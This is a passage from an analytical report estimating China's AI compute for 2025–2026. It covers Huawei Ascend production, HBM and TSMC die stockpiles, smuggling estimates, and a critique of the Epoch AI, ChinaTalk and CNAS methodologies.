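| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | about 870,000 |

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's total production at 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), compared with about 23 million H100e for the 5.9 million chips it expects Nvidia to produce. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's output reaches only 6% of Nvidia's.

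Chips with foreign HBM account for about a third of the units but more than 40% of the compute, mainly because the 910C is the fastest chip in the table. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during 2026. Just to replace the compute in that year's 910Cs, Huawei would have to make about 650,000 more 950s in 2027.

The rows differ in reliability. The 950PR figure comes from a plan reported by Tom's Hardware, and in March RTHK (2026), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, attributed the same number to two insiders. The 910C and 950DT figures come from modelling, and Epoch AI describes its smuggling estimate as highly speculative. Epoch AI also notes that its total matches the 1.5 million chips that the Wall Street Journal said Huawei expected to ship. The match is weaker support than it seems, because half of the model's total comes from a Huawei plan.

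### Chinese HBM alone, to 2028

Epoch AI also estimates what Huawei could make if its only HBM came from CXMT and XMC. In 2026 Huawei would be limited to the 240,000 950DTs, equivalent to about 120,000 H100e, or roughly 0.5% of Nvidia's output. By 2028 it could make just under a million H100e, about 1% of Nvidia's output.

The estimate uses SemiAnalysis's forecasts for CXMT's HBM capacity, which reaches 55,000 wafers a month in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese designers compete for it. XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei.

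Compute grows eightfold in two years, although year-end capacity only slightly more than triples. Most of the difference comes from the timing rule, because most of the capacity added in 2026 arrives too late to count toward that year's chips. With a straight-line ramp, about 725,000 wafers would go into the 2028 chips, seven times as many as in 2026. Epoch AI also expects better yields, and Huawei plans to move to the Ascend 960, which should be twice as fast as the 950.

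Measured by memory bandwidth, the same chips are equivalent to 0.3 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million in 2028, or 3.2% of Nvidia's output. Chinese production therefore lags less for decode than the H100e figure implies.

This path leaves out the 950PR, whose memory is probably Chinese too. Adding that chip would raise the 2026 figure from 120,000 to about 500,000 H100e, so the path is not a forecast of Huawei's total output. It is not a strict lower limit either, because Epoch AI assumes that HBM remains the tightest constraint until 2028. If logic dies or packaging run short first, Epoch AI's figures become upper limits.

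### What had happened by late 2026

CXMT's progress has been too slow for a quick ramp. In late October, two people told Reuters that only 20% to 30% of the company's HBM3E, an advanced generation of HBM, was usable, compared with about 70% at the Korean market leader SK Hynix. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) adds that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and that one source expected limited production within two months. In tests, the memory performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* had already reported small-scale production, but this may refer to the samples.

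At a 25% yield, CXMT gets little more than a third as many good stacks from the same wafers as it would at 70%. HBM3-level performance may not be much of a problem, because Epoch AI thinks the 950DT can use HBM3-class memory. Timing is a bigger problem, because with a five-month lag, HBM3E wafers that CXMT starts in November or December would end up in finished chips in the spring of 2027. Unless CXMT was already supplying another suitable type of HBM in quantity, many of the 240,000 950DTs in Epoch AI's model will slip into 2027.

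Other evidence points to a memory shortage. By September Huawei had raised its quoted price for a 950DT card by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that by November Huawei was telling some clients to find their own memory.

The 950PR is further along. It entered mass production in March or April, depending on the report, with full shipments due in the second half of the year. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports Huawei's September announcement that its Ascend 950 supernodes, large groups of linked chips, were in commercial use. The announcement did not include the number of 950 chips. To ship 750,000 mostly between July and December, Huawei would have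 to deliver up to 125,000 a month, nearly twice its average rate for all Ascends in 2025.

An error in the 950PR estimate would also change Huawei's total the most. If none of the 950DTs with Chinese HBM arrived in 2026, the total would fall by about 121,000 H100e. A one-third shortfall in the 950PR would lower it slightly more, by about 126,000. If both happened, Huawei would produce around 630,000 H100e instead of 880,000.

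Weak demand is unlikely to explain any shortfall. Liang (2026) reports in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that the 910C had sold out there by August, and Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei admitted in September that supply could not keep up.

Huawei's AI chip revenue suggests lower production than Epoch AI's unit estimates. Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times story summarised in Reuters' *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year* (2026). Dividing those figures by Epoch AI's unit estimates gives an average of about $9,400 per chip in 2025 and $8,000 in 2026, but Epoch AI lists the Ascend 910B, a slower chip than the 910C, at about $16,000. At that price, Huawei's revenue would cover only about 470,000 chips in 2025 and 750,000 in 2026.

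Several factors could explain the gap. Huawei may give large discounts, or install many chips in its own cloud without recording a sale. The 950PR uses cheaper memory and may sell for much less than the 910B did. The $12 billion also covered only orders that Huawei had received by the spring, before it raised prices. Still, the revenue figures are a reason to treat 1.5 million as nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle.

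### Why the 2025 figures differ so much

Published figures for Huawei's 2025 output range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, while people familiar with Huawei's plans gave figures of 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire, who collects these figures, used 800,000 as a deliberately aggressive assumption. But Patel and colleagues had already estimated Huawei's output at 805,000, including 653,000 910Cs. After the year ended, the market research firm IDC counted about 812,000 Huawei cards, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*.

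If all 200,000 chips were 910Cs, they would add about 154,000 H100e to China's stock, whereas the SemiAnalysis mix would add about 550,000. The difference nearly equals all the legally imported compute in ChinaTalk's tally.

Some of the spread comes from confusing dies with chips. A 910C has two logic dies and a 910B has one. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a Bloomberg story from September 2025, reports that Huawei planned up to 1.6 million dies for 2026 but only about 600,000 910Cs, which would use 1.2 million of those dies. Counting all 1.6 million as finished chips would overstate output by at least 60%, even if Huawei put every remaining die into a single-die chip. Limited memory supply may also delay turning dies into finished chips. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million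 910Bs, far more than Huawei could finish.

Estimators also disagree about whether a chip with foreign parts counts as Chinese production. SemiAnalysis includes Ascends with dies from either SMIC or TSMC. The Commerce Department's figure would make more sense if it covered only chips with dies from Chinese factories, though McGuire's account doesn't specify this. The origin of the die is irrelevant to a count of China's compute, because a 910C with TSMC dies works just as well. It does matter for forecasts, because Huawei can't repeat production that depended on parts it can no longer buy.

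Chips can also be produced in one year and shipped in the next. At the 2025 rate, a two-month delay between assembly and delivery would move about 130,000 chips into 2026. Bloomberg reported that Huawei had struggled to ship 910Cs for much of 2025, so the delay may have been longer for some chips.

Estimates for one year can be misattributed to another. McGuire says that SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to complete only 200,000 to 300,000 chips in 2025 because of a shortage of HBM. The September report by Patel and colleagues gives a similar range, 250,000 to 300,000, but for 2026 and only for chips made with Chinese HBM. The date a figure was published also matters. In July 2025 Epoch AI cited a target of 400,000 Ascends for the year, half of what it now estimates Huawei made.

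About 800,000 is the best-supported figure for finished chips, because SemiAnalysis and IDC reached similar numbers by different methods, SemiAnalysis from parts and IDC from shipments. Their agreement is not conclusive, because IDC's count probably includes less powerful products. IDC also reports that Nvidia shipped 2.2 million cards in China in 2025, several times the number of H20s it could have sold before the April ban. Some of Huawei's 812,000 cards may likewise not be 910-series chips. Huawei said in September 2026 that it had deployed more than 1,000 supernodes built from 910Cs, which gives some support to the higher figures. At 384 chips each, those systems alone would contain at least 384,000 910Cs, though some of them will date from 2026.

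### The other designers and ChinaTalk's total

Huawei is the largest of at least a dozen Chinese chip designers. In April 2026, ChinaTalk published a tally of total shipments to date for eleven chip lines from ten of these designers, though several of its figures were older.

| Designer | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei (Ascend 910C) | 650,000 | 498,971 |
| Huawei (Ascend 910B) | 600,000 | 201,798 |
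| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,030 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,560 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 |
| Iluvatar | 53,000 | 9,600 |
| MetaX | 25,000 | 6,075 |
| Moore Threads | 25,000 | 3,750 |
| Biren | 12,000 | 2,304 |
| Total | 2,445,000 | about 904,000 |

Huawei made only about half of the chips but supplied more than three quarters of the compute. The other designers' chips average 0.17 H100e each, barely more than an H20, so even large errors in the count of those chips have little effect on the total.

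Some of those errors are visible. ChinaTalk's counts for Iluvatar, Moore Threads and Enflame stop around mid-2025, and its counts for MetaX and Biren seem to as well. According to IDC data reported in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*, MetaX accounted for 4% of the 1.65 million cards that Chinese vendors shipped in 2025, or about 66,000. That is well over twice ChinaTalk's figure for all of MetaX's shipments. Correcting the MetaX figure would add only about 10,000 H100e.

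ChinaTalk gives a 90% interval of 560,000 to 1.1 million H100e and attributes its width mainly to uncertainty about how fast the chips are, especially Huawei's. According to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100, while its peak speed implies 77%. Using 60% would lower the total by about 109,000 H100e. The interval also has to cover errors in the number of Huawei chips, but ChinaTalk's count of 1.25 million Ascends is close to the 1.31 million that Patel and colleagues give for 2024 and 2025 combined.

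The designers' 2026 targets are a poor basis for a national total because the companies compete for the same wafers and memory. Tom's Hardware reports that Cambricon aimed to make 500,000 chips in 2026, and IDC counted about 116,000 shipped in 2025. Cambricon and Huawei both depend on SMIC's limited advanced capacity, and Popa notes that Cambricon's latest sales fell short of expectations as chip supply tightened. Adding Cambricon's full target to Huawei's 1.5 million would assume that both companies get all the parts they want.

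The research firm DIGITIMES forecast that Chinese vendors would ship 2.12 million high-end cloud chips in 2026, 136% more than in 2025, and that Huawei would take more than half of the domestic market. The growth rate implies about 900,000 chips for 2025, just over half of IDC's count, presumably because DIGITIMES leaves out slower chips. If Huawei accounts for 1.06 million to 1.5 million of the 2026 total, the other designers will ship roughly 620,000 to 1.06 million. At ChinaTalk's average of 0.17 H100e each, those chips would add 105,000 to 180,000 H100e, or somewhat more if the newer ones are faster. Even at the top of that range, the other designers combined would add about a fifth as much compute as Epoch AI expects from Huawei.

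## Accounting for stockpiled dies, memory and chips

About a third of the chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 depend on foreign memory that Chinese companies bought before the export controls or have smuggled in since. Estimates of Chinese factory capacity leave such parts out, so analysts track them the way a shop tracks its inventory:

remaining stock = opening stock + purchases − use

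The dies and memory used include those lost in assembly. At a packaging yield of 80%, making 100 working chips uses enough dies and memory for 125. Logic dies, memory stacks and finished chips need separate accounts because they come from different suppliers and run out at different times.

### Logic dies from TSMC

US restrictions cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, but Huawei later obtained millions of TSMC-made Ascend dies through front companies. TrendForce, citing Reuters, reported that Huawei placed its orders through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and that the dies then went to China for packaging into AI processors. The arrangement became public in October 2024, after the research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die. Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?* reports that TSMC notified the American and Taiwanese governments and suspended shipments to Sophgo.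 Sophgo denied any connection with Huawei.

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million dies this way. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a March 2025 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites government officials for a lower figure of more than 2 million. Epoch AI says Huawei bought roughly $500 million of wafers, which is compatible with both figures. At an assumed $10,000 per wafer, that would buy 50,000 wafers with about 4 million dies on them. A yield of 73% would then give 2.9 million good dies, and a yield of 50% would give 2 million.

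In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected this "die bank" to run out within nine months, or by about June 2026. Their production figures allow a rough check. They count 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, which have one die each. For 2025 they count 805,000, including 653,000 910Cs, which have two. If all the 2024 chips were 910Bs and the packaging yield was 80%, Huawei used about 2.46 million dies over the two years. If TSMC made all of them, about 440,000 of the 2.9 million would have been left at the start of 2026, enough for fewer than 180,000 910Cs. If TSMC supplied only 2 million, its dies ran out during 2025 and SMIC must have made the other 460,000.

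This matters for Epoch AI's 2026 estimate, which includes 430,000 910Cs. At the same packaging yield, those chips need nearly 1.1 million dies, so more than half would have to come from SMIC. SMIC could have supplied them if it made as many Ascend dies in 2025 as Patel and colleagues expected. But if SMIC made few or none of the earlier Ascend dies, as McGuire thinks possible, a shortage of dies would hold 910C production well below 430,000. The teardown that found TSMC dies in the 910C can't settle the question, because it covered "multiple samples", according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025), and these reveal little about hundreds of thousands of chips.

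New purchases of TSMC dies have probably stopped. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department limited advanced chip production to designers on an approved list, which CSIS thought would probably stop even front companies from buying dies. But Patel and colleagues believe Huawei was still using shell companies in 2025 to have TSMC make its networking chips, which would leave more of SMIC's capacity for Ascends.

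### Memory bought before the controls

Chinese buyers had four months' warning of the HBM controls, because the American plan leaked to Bloomberg in August 2024. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung, which had struggled to sell its HBM to Western chip designers, supplied 11.4 million stacks directly to China. It shipped 7 million of them in December 2024, after the rule was announced but before companies had to comply. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million.

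Epoch AI estimates how many of those 13 million 16-gigabyte stacks Huawei had left at the start of 2026. It assumes that Huawei got 80% of them and that its packaging yield was 80%.

| Item | Calculation | Stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's share of the stockpile | 13 million × 0.8 | 10.4 million |
| Used in Ascend 910Bs | 300,000 chips × 4 stacks ÷ 0.8 | −1.5 million |
| Used in Ascend 910Cs | 610,000 chips × 8 stacks ÷ 0.8 | −6.1 million |
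| Left at the start of 2026 | | 2.8 million |

Eight stacks per chip would make 350,000 910Cs from the remaining 2.8 million, and after packaging losses about 280,000 would work.

The result is very sensitive to both assumptions because it is a small difference between two large numbers. The next table shows how many more 910Cs the stockpile could support under other values of these assumptions, holding past production fixed.

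| Huawei's share of the stockpile | 70% packaging yield | 75% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 36,000 | 93,000 | 150,000 | 264,000 |
| 80% | 150,000 | 215,000 | 280,000 | 410,000 |
| 90% | 264,000 | 337,000 | 410,000 | 556,000 |

Raising Huawei's share from 80% to 90% adds 130,000 chips, an increase of almost half. If the share was about 58%, Huawei had no memory left. The yield has just as much effect, since a lower yield means Huawei wasted more memory in the past and will waste more of what remains. CSIS's industry sources put the 910C's packaging yield at about 75% in early 2025, which would reduce the estimate to 215,000 chips.

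Both assumptions are hard to check. Huawei's 80% share of the memory is close to its share of the compute in ChinaTalk's tally of Chinese chips, but other designers may have stockpiled more or less memory than they later used. The remaining 2.6 million stacks should be counted under those designers.

Another weak point is the starting date. Epoch AI subtracts only the stacks used in chips that Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025, which is right if Huawei still held its whole share of the 13 million stacks in late 2024. But Patel and colleagues describe the 13 million as China's total procurement, so Huawei may have used some of them earlier in 2024. Subtracting the stacks used in all the Ascends that Patel and colleagues count for 2024 and 2025 would leave fewer than 600,000, enough for about 57,000 910Cs. That would fit their forecast that foreign memory would run out around the end of 2025,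 whereas Epoch AI expects it to last into 2026.

It is also unclear which memory the controls cover. Patel and colleagues say the December 2024 rule applied to anything more advanced than HBM2E, an older generation, but Epoch AI says the Samsung stockpile was largely HBM2E. If Huawei could still buy HBM2E legally, the estimate would also have to include new purchases. This seems unlikely, because Samsung would have had little reason to rush out 7 million stacks in a month if it could have kept selling them.

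### Smuggled memory

Epoch AI estimates smuggled memory from the accounts of two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, which allegedly supplied HBM to China. Both publish their revenue every month. Epoch AI treats any revenue above the normal level as smuggling and converts it into memory:

smuggled gigabytes = (revenue − normal revenue) ÷ $15 per gigabyte

It then assigns 80% of the memory to Huawei, enough for about 150,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2025. At an 80% packaging yield, those chips would need 24 million gigabytes, so the two distributors would have had to sell 30 million gigabytes in total, for about $450 million.

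The smuggled memory raises the 2026 estimate indirectly. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei put it into 910Cs in 2025, which saved an equal amount of the older stockpile for 2026. Adding those 150,000 chips to the 280,000 gives its 2026 estimate of 430,000 910Cs. Epoch AI also assumes that the smuggled memory was HBM3 or HBM3E, but Bloomberg Government reports that TechInsights found an older generation in the 910Cs it took apart. That finding doesn't support the assumed substitution, but TechInsights examined too few chips to rule it out.

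Epoch AI rightly tells readers to treat this speculative estimate as a scenario. A distributor's revenue can rise for lawful reasons, and the result depends on what level of revenue the estimator considers normal. The method also misses any memory that other companies smuggled. Patel and colleagues thought the CoAsia and Faraday route had closed by September 2025, because the companies' revenue had returned to normal, but they suspected there were other routes.

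The assumed price matters as much as the revenue. Epoch AI calls $15 per gigabyte "very conservative" elsewhere in its report, where it is calculating the cost of a given amount of memory and a low price keeps that cost down. But when it converts revenue into memory, a low price produces a larger amount. Doubling the price to $30 would cut the 150,000 chips to 75,000 and the 910C total to 355,000.

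A price of $15 per gigabyte looks reasonable for 2025. It implies $360 for a 24-gigabyte stack, and Stan quotes a Shenzhen broker as saying that an HBM3E unit cost several hundred dollars in China a year ago. But by November 2026 the broker's price had reached about $4,000, or $167 per gigabyte for the same stack. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes 80,000 Ascend 950DTs with smuggled memory. If the distributors had received $167 per gigabyte all year, the same revenue would have paid for the memory in only about 7,000. The actual correction should be smaller, because prices rose during the year and middlemen keep part of what the final buyer pays.

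Smugglers also get HBM into China by a route that distributors' revenue may not reveal, which The Information describes in *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea*. The rules ban exports of HBM on its own, but whether they restrict a packaged chip depends on its processor. According to Stan's summary, one smuggler designs processors too weak for data centres and has packaging firms outside China attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to them. Workshops in China then remove the memory and throw the processors away. Many stacks crack or warp on the way, so an estimate based on the number of packages crossing the border would have to allow for those losses. The Information gives no volumes. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with export rules.

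Without smuggled memory, Huawei would make about 155,000 fewer H100e in 2026, a reduction of about 18%. Most of the reduction comes from the 910Cs, so the 2026 total depends more on the estimate of smuggling in 2025 than on the estimate for 2026.

### Hoarded chips

The largest reported stock of finished chips is the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler was including Hong Kong when he said in mid-July that very few H200s had been delivered. Nearly all of the stockpile must therefore have arrived in the 16 weeks before Reuters reported it in early November, at about 37,000 chips a week. That is a third of Nvidia's average weekly output of all AI chips, based on Epoch AI's estimate of 5.9 million for the year. Nvidia could have supplied chips at this rate if it had made many of the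 H200s earlier, but the short delivery period is another reason to doubt the size of the stockpile.

*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's licensed allowance has to stay outside the mainland. A company could store those chips or run them in a data centre in Malaysia, where they would count as remote access.

In mid-November, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters story, cited two people who said traders and intermediaries on the mainland had also started stockpiling restricted Nvidia chips. Buyers feared that a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would prompt Washington to crack down on smuggling. Hoarding had already been very profitable. AsiaOne had reported that by the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about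 $920,000) on the mainland, roughly three times the price a year earlier.

Nobody has published an estimate of how many chips these traders hold. An estimate of smuggling should already include these chips, because it counts chips from the moment they enter China, so adding them separately would count them twice. But an analyst comparing supply with workloads needs to exclude them from the number of chips in use.

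Hoarded chips can also return to the market quickly. Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reports that sellers began offering thousands of Nvidia B300s after the US remote-access rule took effect on 19 November. The chips were meant for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Even 10,000 would equal only 25,000 H100e, but an analyst who counted them as remote access in early November might have had to remove them by the end of the month. If smugglers bought them, the analyst would have to add them back as owned compute.

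### Turning a stockpile into yearly output

Counting parts when a company buys them and again when it assembles them can inflate a total considerably. CSIS calculated in March 2025 that Huawei had enough TSMC dies for a million 910Cs, or about 750,000 after packaging losses. Those 750,000 chips would equal about 576,000 H100e. Anyone who counted them as compute in March 2025 and later added the 650,000 910Cs in ChinaTalk's tally would have counted many of the same dies twice.

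Company forecasts can already include stockpiled dies. Huawei's projections for 2025 and 2026 did, according to a Bloomberg story quoted by IEEE ComSoc, an engineering society's technology blog. Adding Huawei's die bank to those projections would therefore count the same dies twice.

Another mistake is to assume that production drawn from a stockpile can be repeated every year. By Epoch AI's figures, Huawei used 7.6 million of its 10.4 million HBM stacks between late 2024 and the end of 2025. At that rate, the remaining 2.8 million would last about five months. Repeating 2025's production with the same chips would take several million new stacks a year, but Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make only about 2 million in 2026. In late November, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.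 Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without identifying the manufacturer, so the brand on a chip's memory doesn't prove that China can make more of it.

But output doesn't have to fall when a stockpile runs out if the company can design around the scarce part, as Huawei did with the Ascend 950PR.

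## Estimating smuggled chips

Smuggled chips appear in neither Nvidia's reported sales to China nor the output of Chinese factories, so analysts have to infer their number from court cases, journalism and trade records. The most detailed public estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), puts the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

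Epoch AI makes two separate estimates of the number of smuggled chips. The diversion estimate starts from known cases of chips leaving lawful channels outside China, and the resale estimate starts from the number of vendors selling restricted chips inside the country. Both cover only finished chips and servers that physically entered China, so they exclude smuggled memory and chips that Chinese companies lawfully rent in South-East Asia.

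### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI lists 12 smuggling cases from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents. Some of the cases come from prosecutors and others from reporters. For example, *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* (Liu) describes a Chinese appliance company's $120 million order for 300 servers with eight H100s each, which Epoch counts as 2,400 chips.

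Two cases account for about 90% of the compute. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro, a Californian server maker, with conspiring to divert its servers to China. In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. The office gives a value for the servers sent to China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth were sent. Epoch AI counts the whole $2.5 billion, which it converts to 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. Half of those chips are Nvidia B200s, an early Blackwell model equivalent to about 2.5 H100e each.

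The other large case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but that Nvidia had catalogued equipment containing only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 chips as 111,000 H100e. The evidence is much weaker than in the Supermicro case, because a chip missing from the catalogue could be in storage or at another site outside China.

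Epoch AI therefore makes three adjustments:

1. It allows for chips that never arrived. It assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips.
2. It allows for false or exaggerated allegations by treating reports as 80% accurate at the median, with a 90% interval of 61% to 94%.
3. It divides by the detection rate, the share of diverted compute that has come to public attention. The median is about 25%.

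The table applies the first adjustment, using the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges.

| Case | Type of evidence | Alleged H100e | H100e reaching China, at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | Criminal charges | 141,000 | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed | Press allegation | 111,000 | 55,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | Mixed | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Total | | 282,000 | 191,000 |

Multiplying 191,000 by 0.8 gives about 153,000 H100e, and dividing that by 0.25 gives about 610,000. Skipping the first two adjustments and dividing 282,000 by 0.25 would give 1.13 million, but this assumes that every alleged chip reached China and multiplies any error in that assumption by four.

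Epoch AI's own estimate of diverted compute is lower still, at 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Its simulation samples from the full range of each input, so the result need not match the sum of the midpoints. For example, if most of the samples for Megaspeed are closer to zero than to 50,000, that would explain much of the difference.

### The detection rate

Nearly all the uncertainty in the diversion estimate comes from the detection rate. Epoch AI's 90% interval for this rate is 10% to 80% in the main text of its report, but 10% to 60% in a note. Dividing 153,000 H100e by 80% gives 190,000, and dividing by 10% gives 1.5 million, a range that covers almost all of the published interval. With an upper limit of 60%, the low end would be 255,000.

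Epoch AI bases its 25% detection rate for chip smuggling partly on the rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, since catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. This is a sensible reason to reject the much lower rates found for some illicit trades, but it doesn't show that the rate for chips is 25%.

The calculation also requires the share of compute detected, which may differ from the share of smugglers detected. Large operations involve more orders, payments and witnesses. If investigators catch most large operations but few small ones, they could miss 90% of the smugglers and still find most of the chips.

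A fixed detection rate also makes the estimate jump whenever a large case becomes public. The Supermicro case accounts for about 340,000 of the 610,000 H100e in the simple calculation above. Without it, the same method would have given about 270,000. But the charges only moved chips from the undetected group to the detected group, so they should have raised the estimated detection rate as well as the total. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 rose similarly, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e, after news of the Supermicro charges.

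### From vendors to a total

Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so many vendors advertise openly and reporters can count them. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to have the chips. The resale estimate builds on these counts:

smuggled chips per year = vendors × average chips per vendor ÷ share of chips sold through vendors

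For 2024, Epoch AI uses a 90% interval of 38 to 150 vendors and a 95% interval of 204 to 12,000 chips per vendor. Both come from an earlier estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for CNAS. Epoch AI also assumes that vendors handle 82% of smuggled chips, with a 90% interval of 57% to 96%, because some buyers arrange their own imports.

The geometric midpoints of the two ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,565 chips per vendor. Multiplying them gives 118,000 chips, or 144,000 after dividing by 82%. But the range for volume is so skewed that a few very large vendors raise the average well above the typical value. If volumes follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities of this kind, the average vendor sells about 2,700 chips and the total rises to nearly 250,000, again after dividing by 82%.

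The more typical figure depends on how the simulation treats the vendors. If it draws one volume for all of them, most rounds miss the very large values, so the median stays near 144,000 and the range is very wide. If it draws a separate volume for each vendor, the large and small ones average out, so almost every round lands near 250,000 for a given number of vendors. Epoch AI considers the first range unrealistically wide and the second unrealistically narrow, so it uses a compromise in which vendors' volumes vary individually but tend to be high or low in the same years.

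The estimate for 2025 starts with a range of 20 to 200 vendors, because fewer journalists counted them that year. Epoch AI also allows for larger volumes between April and July, when the United States had stopped H20 sales. The Financial Times reported that vendors sold more than $1 billion of restricted chips in those months, with one company, Gate of the Era, handling almost $400 million. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion to about 44,000 H100e. Its final estimate for 2025 averages 120,000 H100e a quarter, which implies that the newspaper found a little over a third of the trade in that period.

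The estimate for both years is 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. It could easily be too high. A store that advertises chips may not have any, and a chip that passes from one broker to another is counted twice if both report the sale. Reporters spoke to only 25 of the 70 distributors in one investigation and 11 of the 100 stores in the other, so the figures for most of the market are extrapolated from those conversations.

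The two methods use separate calculations but share some evidence. Five of the 12 diversion cases also appear in Epoch AI's resale list, and the Financial Times found Supermicro servers among the most popular products on the Chinese market. The overlap between their results is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if the methods were unrelated.

### Why the blend is higher than expected

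Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging random draws, with more weight on diversion because it has better evidence. The combined median is 660,000. That is higher than the simple average of the two medians (530,000 for diversion and 700,000 for the other estimate), which is 615,000, even though the extra weight on diversion should pull the result below that average.

This happens because both distributions have a long tail of high values. In a hypothetical example, two methods each give 100, 200 or 600 with equal probability, so each has a median of 200. Drawing one value from each method gives nine equally likely pairs. Five of the pairs include a 600, and the median of the nine averages is 350. A high draw raises the average more than a low draw lowers it, so the median of the averages is higher than the median of either method.

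The same effect appears in Epoch AI's figures. If both distributions are lognormal and the draws are independent, a 60% weight on diversion gives a median of about 660,000 H100e and an interval of 290,000 to 1.5 million, almost exactly the published result. The effect also appears in the yearly figures, where the medians for 2024 and 2025 add up to 639,000 H100e but the median for the two years together is 663,000.

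Averaging draws is a questionable way to combine two estimates of the same quantity. An overestimate from one method can cancel an underestimate from the other, which makes the combined range narrower than either original. Each round could instead pick one method at random, using diversion 60% of the time. With the same assumptions, this gives a median of about 590,000 and an interval of 190,000 to 1.9 million, which better reflects the possibility that one method is wrong.

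Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000 H100e, but its blended estimate leaves slightly more than a 5% chance that the total is lower, and its diversion estimate alone leaves roughly a 20% chance. A total of 250,000 is unlikely but plausible, particularly if Megaspeed's missing chips never went to China.

### CNAS, ChinaTalk and the mix of chips

CNAS published an estimate for 2024, and ChinaTalk extended it to 2025. The table gives medians and 90% intervals from Epoch AI's comparison, in thousands.

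| Period | Unit | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Chips | 136 (17–772), CNAS | 169 (66–440) |
| 2025 | Chips | 216 (123–388), ChinaTalk | 280 (110–751) |
| Both years | Chips | 378 (191–1,012), CNAS and ChinaTalk | 466 (211–1,086) |
| 2024 | H100e | 103 (13–599), CNAS | 159 (64–419) |
| 2025 | H100e | 312 (176–565), ChinaTalk | 480 (189–1,289) |
| Both years | H100e | 452 (194–1,345), ChinaTalk | 663 (294–1,593) |

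Epoch AI's total is 23% higher than CNAS's in chips but 47% higher in H100e, because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved better chips. For 2024, it assumes that about 83% were Hoppers and most of the rest were older A100s, while CNAS assumed that about 67% were Hoppers. An A100 equals 0.32 H100e, so the average chip is worth 0.94 H100e in Epoch AI's estimate and 0.76 in CNAS's.

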